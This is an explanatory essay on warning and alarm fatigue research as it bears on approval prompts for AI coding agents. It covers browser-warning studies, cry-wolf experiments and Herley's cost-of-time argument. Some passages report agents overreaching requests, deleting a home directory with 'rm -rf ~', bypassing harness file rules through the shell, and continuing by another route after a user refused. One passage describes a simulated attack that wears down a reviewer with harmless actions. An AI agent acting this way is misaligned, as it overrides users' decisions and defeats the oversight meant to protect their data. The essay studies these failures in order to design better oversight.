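# What Research on Warning Fatigue and Habituation Shows About Approval Prompts for AI Agents

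## Warnings, alarms and approval prompts: the basic concepts

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or deny one action that an AI agent is about to take. Agents that edit files, run commands, send messages or spend money show these prompts so that a person can check an action before it takes effect. Psychologists and engineers have studied similar warnings for decades, including browser warnings about unsafe sites, hospital monitor alarms and cockpit alerts. They have often found that people respond less when warnings are frequent and mostly harmless. This decline, whatever its cause, is called warning fatigue. Hospital staff call it alarm fatigue, and writers on agents call it approval fatigue. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of prompts.

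### One agent session

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test and clear stray files out of a project. A prompt appears when the agent tries to read a settings file outside the project folder, and the developer allows it. More prompts follow for editing a source file, running the test suite, installing a package and running the tests again. The developer allows them all, and nothing bad happens. The next prompt, one short line like the others, is for a command to delete a stray file named `~`. The command is `rm -rf ~`. On a Unix command line, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so this command would erase the developer's documents, photographs and keys.

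The session is invented, but a similar deletion really happened. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one of them, an attempt to remove a file named "~" wiped the user's home directory.

An AI agent that runs on a user's computer connects a large language model, which only produces text, to tools such as a file editor or a command line. The model's output can include a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. A separate program, the harness, carries out the call with the user's privileges and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. One session can run through hundreds of these cycles. The approval prompt appears after the model produces a call and before the harness carries it out. Under per-action approval, every action of a given class, such as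 shell commands, triggers its own prompt.

To answer an approval prompt well, the user has to make two judgements, one of which is what the action will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, and a few show only "Allow this action?". A line such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but Zhong and colleagues point out that approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

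The other judgement is whether the user asked for that effect. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. An action that goes beyond the request is overreach, even if it breaks no rule. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had seen agents do more than they were asked without exceeding their permissions.

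### Four outcomes, and the rates built on them

A harness that selects which actions need a prompt is a detector, like a smoke alarm. In this section, an action is "dangerous" if the user would refuse it once they understood it, and "harmless" otherwise. For each action, the harness either prompts the user or does not.

| | Prompt | No prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | Hit: a prompt precedes the deletion of the home directory | Miss: an allow-listed build command runs a script that copies the user's keys |
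| Harmless action | False alarm: a prompt precedes an ordinary test run | Correct silence: the agent reads a source file and no prompt appears |

Some prompts don't fit the table well. A warning that a file will be overwritten is accurate, because the old contents will be lost, but the developer may have asked the agent to overwrite it. Engineers call a technically correct warning that requires no action a nuisance alarm.

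In a hypothetical session of 200 actions, 2 are dangerous. The harness prompts 50 times, once for a dangerous action. The user allows 48 and denies 2.

- The base rate is how often danger is present among all the cases that could trigger a warning: 2 in 200, or 1%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of warnings shown that concern a real danger: 1 in 50, or 2%.
- The click-through rate is the share of displayed warnings that users dismiss in order to proceed: 48 in 50, or 96%.
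- Adherence is the share that users obey, which is one minus the click-through rate: 4%.

Another common measure, the false-positive rate, has a different denominator. Anthropic defines it as the fraction of harmless actions that a detector blocks. In this example it is 49 out of 198, about 25%. Because dangerous actions are so rare, a harness can let three quarters of the harmless actions through without a prompt, and 98% of the prompts it does produce can still be false alarms.

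Neither click-through nor adherence measures attention. In *Alice in Warningland*, a field study of browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt (2013) note that a person who clicks through has either ignored the warning without reading or understanding it, or made an informed decision that the warning is false or the computer is safe. The ideal click-through rate also depends on how accurate the detector is. Akhawe and Felt put it close to zero for malware warnings, which rely on a list of bad sites with almost no errors. Certificate warnings appear when a browser cannot verify a site's identity, often because the server is badly configured, and specialists disagree about whether users should click through the false ones.

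Adherence can rise even when users still understand a warning poorly. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) describe redesigning the certificate warning in Google's Chrome browser. Adherence rose from 37% to 62%, but their surveys found that comprehension of the new text was still low.

The problem is worse with agents, because an approval prompt usually recommends neither answer and "adherence" can only mean denial. In the invented session, a perfect reviewer would deny the one dangerous action, the deletion, and allow the other 49, for a click-through rate of 98%. The user's rate of 96% looks more careful, but the user may have denied two harmless actions and allowed the deletion.

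### Why a prompt goes unread

Suppose the developer approves the deletion without reading the prompt. A log would show a quick "yes", which could have at least four causes.

*Habituation to pain*, a scoping review, gives the standard definition of habituation as a decline in a behavioural response that results from repeated stimulation and not from tired senses or muscles. The decline is involuntary and does not depend on what a person thinks of the stimulus, so a developer can believe that prompts matter and still fail to take one in. *Learning in Plants*, an article on *Mimosa pudica*, lists the features researchers use to recognise habituation. It sets in faster when the stimulus is weak or comes in rapid succession, and it spreads to similar stimuli. This spread is a problem when a dialog box looks the same whether the command lists a folder or erases it. The response recovers after a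 long rest, and it returns after a strong new stimulus. These last two features suggest making prompts rarer and giving the dangerous ones a distinct appearance, although the effect of the new stimulus also fades with repetition.

In the cry-wolf effect, repeated false alarms make people trust an alarm less, so they respond to true alarms more slowly or less often. A developer who has seen dozens of false alarms still notices the next prompt but discounts it. Changing the prompt's colour or layout does little for this developer. The harness has to be right more often, and the developer needs some way to see that it has improved.

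People can also skip a prompt for good reasons that don't depend on their feelings about the system. Reading takes time and seldom changes the answer, and other work is waiting. *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) tried to separate this kind of reasoning from distrust. Its 56 participants ordered chemicals in a simulated plant while an automatic system checked containers and lit a red light for a bad one. The share of true alarms was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, depending on the group, and participants could not check an alarm against other information. They responded to over 90% of alarms in the two most reliable conditions. In the other conditions, their response rates roughly matched the reliability they perceived. Trust ratings, however, were lowest at 50%, where an alarm was hardest to predict, and higher on both sides.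 Perceived reliability predicted responses directly, with no sign that it did so through trust.

Wiczorek and Manzey attribute this to rational consideration, which is perhaps half right. Participants won two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, so the best policy for points alone was to ignore every alarm when fewer than half were true. People who still answered some of them were probability matching, which means they responded about as often as alarms had proved true. Wiczorek and Manzey also acknowledge that they measured trust with a single scale. The study still shows that people can stop answering alarms without a loss of trust to explain it. For such users, the remedy is to change how much effort it takes to read a prompt or how useful the prompt is. For example, a prompt can list the files a command would delete, which gives the reader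 something to act on.

Overload occurs when there are too many prompts to read, even if the developer trusts them and rightly considers each one worth reading. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that sends five hundred, and treats the reviewer's attention as a resource that runs out. Zhong and colleagues describe users who face hundreds of prompts in a session and switch on "YOLO mode", which allows everything. Overloaded users need fewer prompts or more reviewers, because clearer wording does not reduce the number of prompts they face.

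Writers on agents tend not to distinguish these causes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval fatigue as users habituating to confirmation prompts until they approve without scrutiny, which assumes that the cause is habituation. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave a more mixed account, saying that they clicked through familiar prompts, grew less careful over time and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. The distinction matters for software that learns permissions from past approvals. If it treats every approval as a preference, it will expand the agent's permissions even when the user approved only because they were tired.

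Asking people at the moment of decision helps somewhat in learning why they obey or ignore warnings. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just seen a real warning. Users gave many reasons for obeying or proceeding, which varied with context, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. However, habituation is involuntary, so people may not recognize it in themselves and may supply a sensible reason afterwards.

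### Compliance and reliance

People respond to the absence of a warning as well as to its appearance. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent. A developer is complying when they stop to inspect a command because a prompt has appeared, and relying when they leave the desk assuming the harness would show a prompt for anything serious.

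Compliance should depend on the detector's positive predictive value. Reliance, as Wiczorek and Manzey explain, should depend on its negative predictive value, the probability that a situation is safe when the detector is silent. In the invented session, the harness stayed silent for 150 actions and 149 of them were harmless, so its silence was correct more than 99% of the time. Yet it missed one of the two dangerous actions. When danger is rare, the negative predictive value is high almost regardless of how well the detector works.

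That reputation can be badly undeserved. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent could use the command line to get round the rules the harness set for its own file tools. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. Three of the six harnesses they compared let an agent write anywhere in the project without asking, and agents with that permission overwrote credential files and discarded unsaved work. A user may click through every prompt and still feel safe because prompts exist, which combines low compliance with high reliance. If designers remove prompts to spare the user's attention, reliance will probably matter more, because more actions will run without a prompt.

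### What each kind of evidence can establish

*Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a model to show that if each prompt uses up some of a reviewer's attention, escalating everything can be less safe than escalating selectively. This theoretical result identifies a possibility that people might overlook, but it doesn't show how fast real reviewers tire, because it comes from modelling on scored data and involves no human subjects.

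In an experiment, the researcher sets the conditions and assigns people to them at random, so the cause of a difference between groups is known. But changing one condition can also change another. Wiczorek and Manzey varied the reliability of red lights by changing how often bad containers arrived, which also changed the reliability of green lights. The artificial setting is a bigger worry. Akhawe and Felt reviewed earlier laboratory work on certificate warnings, including one study in which 46% of subjects said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another, 36% of the participants who entered their own bank passwords clicked through, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom were playing a role with fake passwords.

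Usage records avoid that problem, since they capture people with their own data at stake and no experimenter present. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warning displays. But a product's design affects its click-through rate. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who meets two faulty sites, leaves the first, and visits the second nine times. Firefox remembered an exception once the user had made it, so its records would show one click-through in two warnings, or 50%. Chrome at that time warned on every visit, so its records would show nine click-throughs in ten warnings, or 90%, for the same behaviour.

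Records also don't establish the cause, even when they are unusually good. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, approval rose by 14.5 percentage points and inline comments fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human-written changes in the same repositories declined, and the agents' changes did not get smaller, so general leniency or easier material probably doesn't explain the rise. The paper concludes that the pattern is consistent with "reflexive habituation under growing workload". That phrase combines two of the four causes, and the data don't show how much each contributed. The data also don't rule out the possibility that reviewers had correctly learned that a given agent's code was usually fine. Experiments inside a live product, like the one that Felt and colleagues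 ran on Chrome's warning, are better at isolating causes because some users get a different design at the same time, though they still record only what people clicked.

Accident reports show how harm comes about, including through sequences that nobody would have thought to test. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge; some reports involved both. These figures don't measure risk. Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or flaws. Most of the reports came from issues that users filed on GitHub, so they over-represent people who notice damage and write it up. Above all, nobody files a report when a developer reads a prompt and no harm follows, so the reports can't show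 how often harm occurs.

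## When ignoring a warning is rational

Dismissing warnings unread may be a good decision if the time spent reading them outweighs the harm avoided by heeding the rare real one. Whether this is true of approval prompts depends first on how many of them concern a real danger.

### How many prompts are real

The positive predictive value (PPV) of a prompt follows from three quantities:

PPV = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

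Here p is the base rate, f is the false-alarm (or false-positive) rate, and s is the hit rate, the share of harmful actions that trigger a prompt. The numerator represents prompts for harmful actions, and the denominator represents all prompts.

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 actions an agent takes is harmful. This number and the others in the worked examples are illustrative. If the harness prompts on every action, s and f are both 1, and the user sees 1,000 prompts for each harmful action. Now suppose that the harness prompts only when a filter flags an action, and that the filter flags 90% of harmful actions (s = 0.9) and 5% of harmless ones (f = 0.05). The user then sees about 51 prompts per 1,000 actions, and roughly 1 in 56 of them is for a harmful action. That is about a twentieth as many prompts, and each is about 18 times as likely to be for a harmful action, but 10% of harmful actions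 run without a prompt.

Anthropic has published error rates for a real filter, the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, in which software handles most approvals instead of the user. A fast first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The table applies the formula to these rates, using the same assumed base rate and counting every flag as a prompt. In practice, the classifier blocks the flagged action, and the agent usually looks for another approach.

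| Detector | Hit rate (s) | False-alarm rate (f) | Prompts per 1,000 actions | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on every action | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Illustrative filter | 90% | 5% | 51 | 1 in 56 |
| Claude Code, fast stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 86 | 1 in 92 |
| Claude Code, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 5 | 1 in 6 |

The hit rates for Claude Code are uncertain. They come from 52 dangerous actions by agents working for Anthropic's own employees. The set includes an action only if an employee denied it or someone flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

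When danger is rare, false alarms affect the PPV far more than misses do. If the illustrative filter caught every harmful action, 1 prompt in 51 would be real, barely better than before. Halving its false-alarm rate instead would raise the figure to 1 in 29. The base rate matters just as much. If a better agent took only one harmful action in 10,000, about 1 in 560 of the same filter's prompts would be real. A safer agent therefore makes each prompt less worth reading unless the filter improves too.

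### When reading pays

Reading a prompt pays, on average, if

p × q × L > c

In this rule, p is the chance that the prompt warns of a real harm. It equals the base rate if the harness prompts for every action, and the PPV if a filter selects which actions trigger a prompt. The variable q is the chance that the user will catch the harm by reading the prompt, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and c is the time and effort of reading, beyond the click that the user has to make anyway.

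If q = 0.5, L = $500 and reading a prompt takes 20 seconds for someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, reading it costs $0.33. If the harness prompts on every action, reading one prompt is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $500, or $0.25, so the user does better to approve it unread. With the illustrative filter, reading one is worth about $4.40, well above its cost. Reading breaks even when one prompt in 750 is real. Over 1,000 actions, a user who reads every prompt spends $333 of time to save $250 without the filter, and $17 to save $225 with it.

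A very large potential loss reverses the result. If the harmful action would destroy a production database worth $50,000, reading is worth $25 per prompt even when only 1 prompt in 1,000 is real. On these numbers, the user should read every prompt and do without the filter, which would save $316 of reading per 1,000 actions but add an expected $2,500 in losses from the harmful actions it misses.

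That conclusion depends on q staying at 0.5 through a thousand prompts, which is doubtful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each faced one planted dangerous command. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers who missed the command include both those who didn't read the prompt and those who read it but misunderstood, so these rates don't measure q cleanly, but they are enough to change the answer. With $50,000 at stake, someone who catches 5% of harms saves $2,500 per 1,000 actions, while someone who sees only the filtered prompts and catches 17% saves $7,650.

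*Oversight Has a Capacity* reaches a similar result by simulation. It weights the worst kind of miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and with a tireless reviewer the best policy under that weighting is to escalate almost everything. A further test simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a floor of 20%. Escalating 64% of actions to this reviewer lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, and escalating every action lets 57% through.

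Tiredness is only one reason q can be low. To catch a harm, the reader has to recognise it, and Zhong and colleagues found that prompts show commands instead of their effects on files. The agent also has to obey a refusal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If reading catches just 3% of harms, even a filtered prompt is not worth 20 seconds when $500 is at stake.

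Users can also skim a prompt instead of reading it fully or ignoring it. A two-second glance costs about three cents. In the unfiltered case, a glance that catches one harm in ten is worth five cents, more than it costs. Skimming may therefore be the best response to a long run of mostly harmless prompts.

### Herley's argument from the cost of users' time

Security researchers know this reasoning mainly from Cormac Herley's 2009 paper on advice to ordinary internet users, *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. Herley argued that following such advice takes every user some effort every day but helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. This was his reply to the complaint that people ignore the advice because they are lazy or ignorant. He counted users' effort as an externality of crime, a burden that the criminal neither bears nor gains from.

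Herley begins by estimating the dollar value of users' time. The United States had about 180 million online adults. At twice the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, one hour from each of them was worth $2.6 billion, and a minute a day from each was worth $15.9 billion a year. He argues that people who write security advice treat this time as free.

He then sets a stricter test for advice. Suppose the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and a victim suffers harm H. Advisers usually ask only whether Δp × H is above zero, but Herley asks whether it exceeds the cost of following the advice, which is the same comparison as the reading rule. Advice can even do more damage than the attack, if following it costs more than the entire harm from the attack.

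Herley's main example is phishing, in which a fake site imitates a real login page to steal passwords. Users had learned to check the site's address, but attackers adapted and the advice grew. People had to distrust purely numeric addresses, then spot a digit in place of a letter, then learn that the end of a site's name shows who controls it. Herley and a colleague had earlier estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult. He calculated that this equals the value of 2.6 minutes of each person's time a year at the minimum wage.

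Phishing caught about 0.37% of users a year, and Herley supposes that each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Spread over all users, that is 2.22 minutes each per year, or 0.36 seconds a day. A user who checks addresses for a minute a day spends 365 minutes a year to avoid an expected loss of 2.22 minutes, which is 164 times as long. (Herley gives 0.36 seconds a day as the most time that advice could take and still be worthwhile if it halved the risk. That is the limit for advice that removes the risk entirely. The limit for halving it is 0.18 seconds, which strengthens his case.) The conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. Checking for just two seconds a day would still take more than five times as much of users' time as phishing does, and a minute a day would break even only if each victim lost about 1,600 hours.

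Certificate warnings are closer to approval prompts, because they interrupt a particular action. Herley observes that phishing sites rarely use certificates, and that the few that do have valid ones, so attacks almost never set off a warning. The warnings people see come from legitimate but badly configured sites. He concludes that, to a good approximation, "100% of certificate errors are false positives", and says he knows of no user saved by such an error. This puts p close to zero in the PPV formula, so clearer wording can't make the warning worth reading.

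This estimate is less secure than the one for phishing. People who turn back at a certificate warning seldom learn what would have happened, so we would expect few reports of the warning preventing harm. Herley also says that attackers avoid using certificates because they don't want to risk triggering the warning. If he is right, the base rate of attacks is low partly because the warning exists, and it could rise if everyone ignored the warning. He accepts that browsers can't simply do without certificates.

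Herley concludes from these cases and a similar one about passwords that users' rejection of security advice is "entirely rational from an economic perspective". He doesn't claim that the advice is worthless, and he notes that the paper should not encourage anyone to ignore it. He calls for advice that takes less effort to follow, addresses common harms and goes to the people most at risk.

### Other people's losses and rare disasters

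Herley compares the time of all users with everyone's direct losses, so the totals don't depend on who bears a loss. For an individual, though, who bears it matters a great deal. Large American banks promised to refund stolen money, and federal rules capped a customer's liability at $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days, so a customer could rationally ignore advice that would have saved the bank money.

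Agents can create the same gap between the user's loss and the loss to others. A developer who lets an agent run a faulty database change may lose an afternoon, while the employer loses its customers' records. Suppose the developer's share of the loss is $500 and the company's is $50,000. Under the reading rule, it is rational for the developer to dismiss an unfiltered prompt, but each dismissal costs the company an expected $25. The company could reasonably insist on careful reading if it allowed time for it. A vendor that adds another prompt loses none of the time spent reading it. Herley compares people who issue security advice to villagers who overgraze a common pasture, because each asks for a little effort and together they ask for more than anyone has.

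Herley's argument is weaker for rare disasters. He points out that security experts talk about the worst case while users respond to the average case, and he sides with the users. The average is a sensible guide for a harm as common as phishing. But if one agent action in 100,000 would cost $10 million and q is 0.5, reading each prompt is worth $50. Yet nine out of ten users who approve 10,000 prompts unread will see nothing go wrong, and will probably conclude that reading is pointless. The average also understates how much a loss matters when it would ruin the person or firm that suffers it.

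Few agent actions seem to carry risks of that kind. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public interface and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. An Anthropic model made those judgements from single calls, with little information about what happened afterwards, and the paper warns that one error among the rarer, riskier actions can have serious consequences. L is therefore roughly the effort needed to undo the action in most cases, but enormous in a few, so a user who treats every prompt the same way will be wrong about some of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could show whether an action can be undone, which would give users a rough idea of L before they decide how closely to read.

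### Users who do not know the risk

The reading rule depends on p, and Herley is confident that users have a fair sense of its value. He thinks they understand actual risks better than experts do because they have seen how rarely harm occurs. His argument works for harms people notice. Someone who approves prompts without reading them will find out about a deleted folder, but may never learn that a command copied their keys.

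Past experience is also a poor guide when an attacker can create a long record of harmless prompts and then choose when to act. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates an attack that hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions tire the simulated reviewer enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time.

*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested how well people make security choices when they are told the risk. The researchers gave 150 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, simulated bank accounts holding up to $5 of real money. They told each participant that a script had a 1%, 20% or 50% chance of emptying the account. Participants could switch on two-factor login, which required a code from a text message and cut the risk by either 50%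 or 90%. The researchers valued login time at $4.97 an hour and calculated which choice had the higher expected value.

In the first round, 48% of participants made the better choice, and in the second, 58% did. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, since the choice was yes or no. People did better when the risk was high, with 63% choosing well in the riskiest conditions and 33% in the least risky, where the better choice was always to decline the protection. Most of those who erred at low risk were therefore too careful, whereas users are usually criticized for being careless. The experiment undermines the idea that people reliably weigh drawbacks against benefits, even when they are given the numbers. But it tested a single decision about a setting, and people who have already seen a thousand prompts may behave differently.

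### A policy or a reflex

Herley shows that users lose little by ignoring certain advice, but he doesn't show that this is why they ignore it. He treats their refusal as evidence that the burden of following the advice outweighs the benefit, but a user who ignored it without weighing the two would provide the same evidence.

A rational policy, unlike a reflex, changes when the circumstances do. A developer may sensibly approve prompts unread while an agent works on a throwaway project. If the agent then gets access to a production server and L rises a hundredfold, a developer following a rational policy will start reading the prompts again.

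Redmiles and colleagues found signs of both. Participants were more likely to switch on two-factor login when the stated risk was higher, as a policy requires. But they also tended to stick to their first decision. Even though the researchers randomly assigned everyone new conditions for the second round, people who had switched it on in the first round had 83 times the odds of doing so again, compared with those who had not. Their earlier choice alone explained about 35% of the variation in what they did, while the stated risks and benefits explained between 9% and 15%.

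The Chrome redesign raised adherence without changing how often certificate warnings were true, which is also hard to explain in purely economic terms. The redesign may have changed what users believed, or how much effort it took to proceed.

An early test does not support the rational account's prediction that people will read an agent's prompts more closely once a filter has removed most of the harmless ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance about which kinds of action the agent could take freely, which it had to ask about and which it must never take. They saw fewer prompts for overreach than participants using the other designs, yet approved more of those actions. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under these rules, participants had approved 133 themselves. These approvals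 may not reflect careless reading, because anyone who strongly objected to an action could have banned it, leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts.

### Replies to Herley and his later work

Many practitioners welcomed the paper. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Rational Ignorance* (2009) took its title from the economists' term for not learning something because it would take more effort than the knowledge is worth. Platt (2011) told readers of *Don't Get Me Started*, his column for software developers, that they were at fault for giving instructions they should have known people wouldn't follow.

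Redmiles and colleagues offer a more substantial reply. They overstate Herley's position by reading him as saying that security is never better for the user, but they are right that a population average hides large differences between people. They imagine that a quarter of Mechanical Turk workers have weak passwords and a 20% yearly risk of losing a week's earnings to a hacker, while the rest have a 1% risk. If everyone must use two-factor login, the group loses $126 a week per 1,000 workers, counting the value of their time. If only those who benefit use it, the group gains $96. They acknowledge that the risks are invented, but the example shows how one precaution can waste most people's time and still be well worth it for a minority. They also discuss a theoretical paper by Böhme and Grossklags, who treat users' attention as a scarce public good and recommend rationing interruptions as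 well as improving their design.

Herley later put the point more cautiously in *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011), which says that stronger passwords have both a benefit and a drawback, and that it is unclear which is greater. In work with Florêncio and van Oorschot, he turned from the value of each rule to the total burden on users. *Evaluating Password Advice* (2017) reports their finding that using only strong passwords and never reusing one becomes effectively impossible as a person's accounts multiply. This argument doesn't require users to calculate anything, because there is a limit to what they can do however much they care. It applies directly to developers overloaded with approval prompts.

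*Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) tries to supply the accounting that Herley found missing by extending his three cases into a formal method for identifying the costs and benefits of any kind of security advice. Herley also called for advice to be ranked by importance, but Redmiles (2019), in *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*, found that experts were unable or unwilling to say which behaviours matter most, which leaves users to choose among hundreds of recommendations.

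## Experiments on unreliable alarms and rare dangers

If people ignore warnings because too few of them are true, they should respond more as the share of true warnings rises. Experimenters can test this in a laboratory, where they control how often an alarm is right. For *Cry Wolf* (1984), the book that gave the cry-wolf effect its name, Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers of an electric shock, called it off, and measured their fear when he warned them again. They were less afraid the second time.

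Later researchers replaced the shock with a busy task and an alarm that sounds many times, which is closer to working alongside an agent. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarises an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995) in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of the alarms were true, but clearly more slowly when only 25% were.

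### Probability matching

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. The alarms were green, yellow or red, with cockpit sounds of low, medium or high urgency. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms they could expect to be true, while the other 10% took an all-or-none approach. Bliss's 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, seems to describe the same students. It reports that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

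Matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and each correct decision earns a point. Someone who ignores every alarm earns 75 points. Someone who matches answers 25 alarms, in effect at random. About 6 of those are true, and about 56 of the 75 ignored alarms are false, for a total of about 62 points. If 75 of the alarms are true, answering all of them earns 75 points and matching again earns about 62.

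Each extra alarm a person answers changes the expected score by the same amount, so they should answer every alarm if that amount is positive and none if it is negative. Answering only some alarms can never beat the better of these two policies. Which one is better depends on the stakes. If missing a true alarm does ten times as much damage as answering a false one, then in the 25% case ignoring every alarm loses 250 points, matching loses about 206, and answering all of them loses 75.

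Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms looks like a reasonable compromise when a quarter of alarms are true, but it offers almost no protection when very few are. If 1 approval prompt in 100 concerns a dangerous action, a user who denies 1 in 100 at random will stop only about 1% of the dangerous actions.

People show the same habit outside alarm tasks. In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney note that people tend to spread their choices among uncertain rewards even when this lowers their total reward, and they describe research suggesting that matching is an instinctive response.

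Bliss's figure of 90% may overstate how common matching is. Manzey and colleagues looked at individuals in what seems to be the chemical-plant experiment that Wiczorek and Manzey published in 2010. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, the averages looked like matching, but individual students behaved quite differently from one another. Of the 35 students in those conditions, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered essentially all of them. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students answered nearly every one.

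Even the students who answered some alarms and ignored others responded more often than exact matching would predict. Where half the alarms were true, they answered 66% on average, and where 10% were true, they answered 20%. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm and compromised.

Training may account for some of the difference from Bliss's result. Before the main session, each student in Manzey's experiment practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw a table of the alarm's actual error rates. The share of alarms that are true also matters. When it is 10%, a person who matches their response rate to it will ignore 90% of alarms, which is hard to distinguish from ignoring them all.

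An average approval rate can mislead in the same way. If users deny 7% of the prompts in a product's logs, every user may be denying a few, or most may be denying none.

### When people can check an alarm

The students in that experiment could only guess whether an alarm was true. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new students inspect the container. The inspection took about eight seconds and always showed whether the alarm was true, but students could not do their other task, ordering chemicals, during it.

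The tendency to ignore alarms almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students inspected nearly all of them and made the right decision on 98%, and nobody ignored 90% or more. When 70% were true, students answered more alarms without inspecting them and were right only 82% of the time, so the less reliable alarm led to better decisions. Because the scoring penalised both kinds of error equally, the reluctance to miss a real problem came from the students themselves.

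This caution reduced how much of their other work the students completed. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, they completed about 61 chemical orders on average, compared with 75 in the experiment without inspections. Students still inspected when Manzey and colleagues made the check harder. In a third experiment, with 60 students, a full inspection took about 14 seconds, and only three students ignored more than 80% of alarms. A fourth experiment added another task, and the heavier workload affected the result. Bliss and Dunn had also found earlier that a heavier workload can strengthen the cry-wolf effect.

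This is probably the most encouraging finding in the alarm literature for approval prompts. It suggests that people will tolerate a great many false alarms if they can quickly check each one, and a developer can usually open the script that a command would run. But an agent's user rarely has a check that is always right, because a script may download more code or its effects may depend on files the user hasn't seen.

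Students in the experiment could also keep working without responding to an alarm, because the container moved on after five seconds. But an agent that needs approval waits for an answer, so a user who wants the work to continue has a reason to click "Allow" that the students did not have.

The students also saw relatively few alarms. The error rates reported by Manzey and colleagues imply that the 10% group saw about 84 alarms, about 8 of them true, across the two main blocks of about 13 minutes each. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would still inspect the thousandth alarm after weeks in which almost every inspection found nothing.

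### False alarms compared with misses

Designers who want fewer false alarms usually have to accept more misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested which error does more harm to the alarm's user in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that they published as a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. Three of the four groups had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure.

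Each student completed 80 experimental trials, and the gauge failed in 40 of them. The two imperfect aids were each right on 60% of trials, but one aid's errors were all false alarms and the other's were all misses. The table shows the average response time on trials where the aid correctly sounded, and on comparable trials for the unaided group. The last column shows d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well students distinguished failures from normal trials; higher scores are better.

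| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Response time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The aid prone to false alarms caught every failure, yet students who had it responded more slowly and less accurately than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones, and Dixon and colleagues infer from the delay that they were checking the gauge before they answered. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid did. Their sensitivity (d′) was lower than the unaided group's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

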